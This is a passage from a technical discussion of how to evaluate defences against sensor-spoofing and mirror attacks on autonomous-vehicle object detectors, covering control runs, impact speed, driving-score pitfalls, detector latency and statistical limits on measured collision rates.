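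Each scenario should run with the original and the hardened detector, with and without the attack, using the same traffic and random seeds. An extra run that gives the planner the true boxes shows whether it would have failed even with perfect detections. The runs without the attack are a necessary control, like the ordinary cone in the traffic-cone test by Cao, Wang and colleagues.

Impact speed matters because a detector can make a crash less severe without preventing it, and a collision count doesn't show that difference. If a car travelling at 60 km/h starts braking 20 metres from an obstacle and slows at 6 m/s², it hits the obstacle at about 22 km/h, compared with 60 km/h if it doesn't brake.

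Evaluations should report collisions and unneeded braking separately, because a combined score can hide a trade-off between them. *AD$^2$* (2026) uses a driving score that multiplies the percentage of the route completed by a penalty for infractions. Unless the penalty covers hard braking, a car that brakes for every phantom obstacle but finishes its route with no other infraction scores 100.

The simulator has to recompute the attack at every step, because the car's response changes the geometry. Yahia and colleagues did this for mirrors in the CARLA simulator, using the current distance, tilt and mirror area to calculate how many false points to add. For spoofing, the test should also vary when the attack begins and how its successful frames are grouped, because an attacker who can maintain a phantom for only three frames would time them to do the most harm.

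The simulation also has to include the detector's running time. A defence that delays a box's arrival at the tracker by 0.2 seconds adds 3.3 metres to the stopping distance at 60 km/h, even if the box is perfect. The tracker's settings may also need adjusting after training, since a hardened detector can produce different confidence scores. A fair comparison would report results with the old settings and with settings tuned separately for each detector on clean drives.

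The number of runs limits how precisely a test can estimate failure rates. Guesmi and Shafique describe a study that calculated its collision rate from ten trials. If a hardened detector has no collisions in ten independent trials, the true rate could still be as high as 26% at 95% confidence. With 100 collision-free trials, the limit falls to about 3%. Measuring unneeded stops in clean driving takes even longer, because they should be rare. Thirty hours without one would show only that the rate is probably below one every ten hours.
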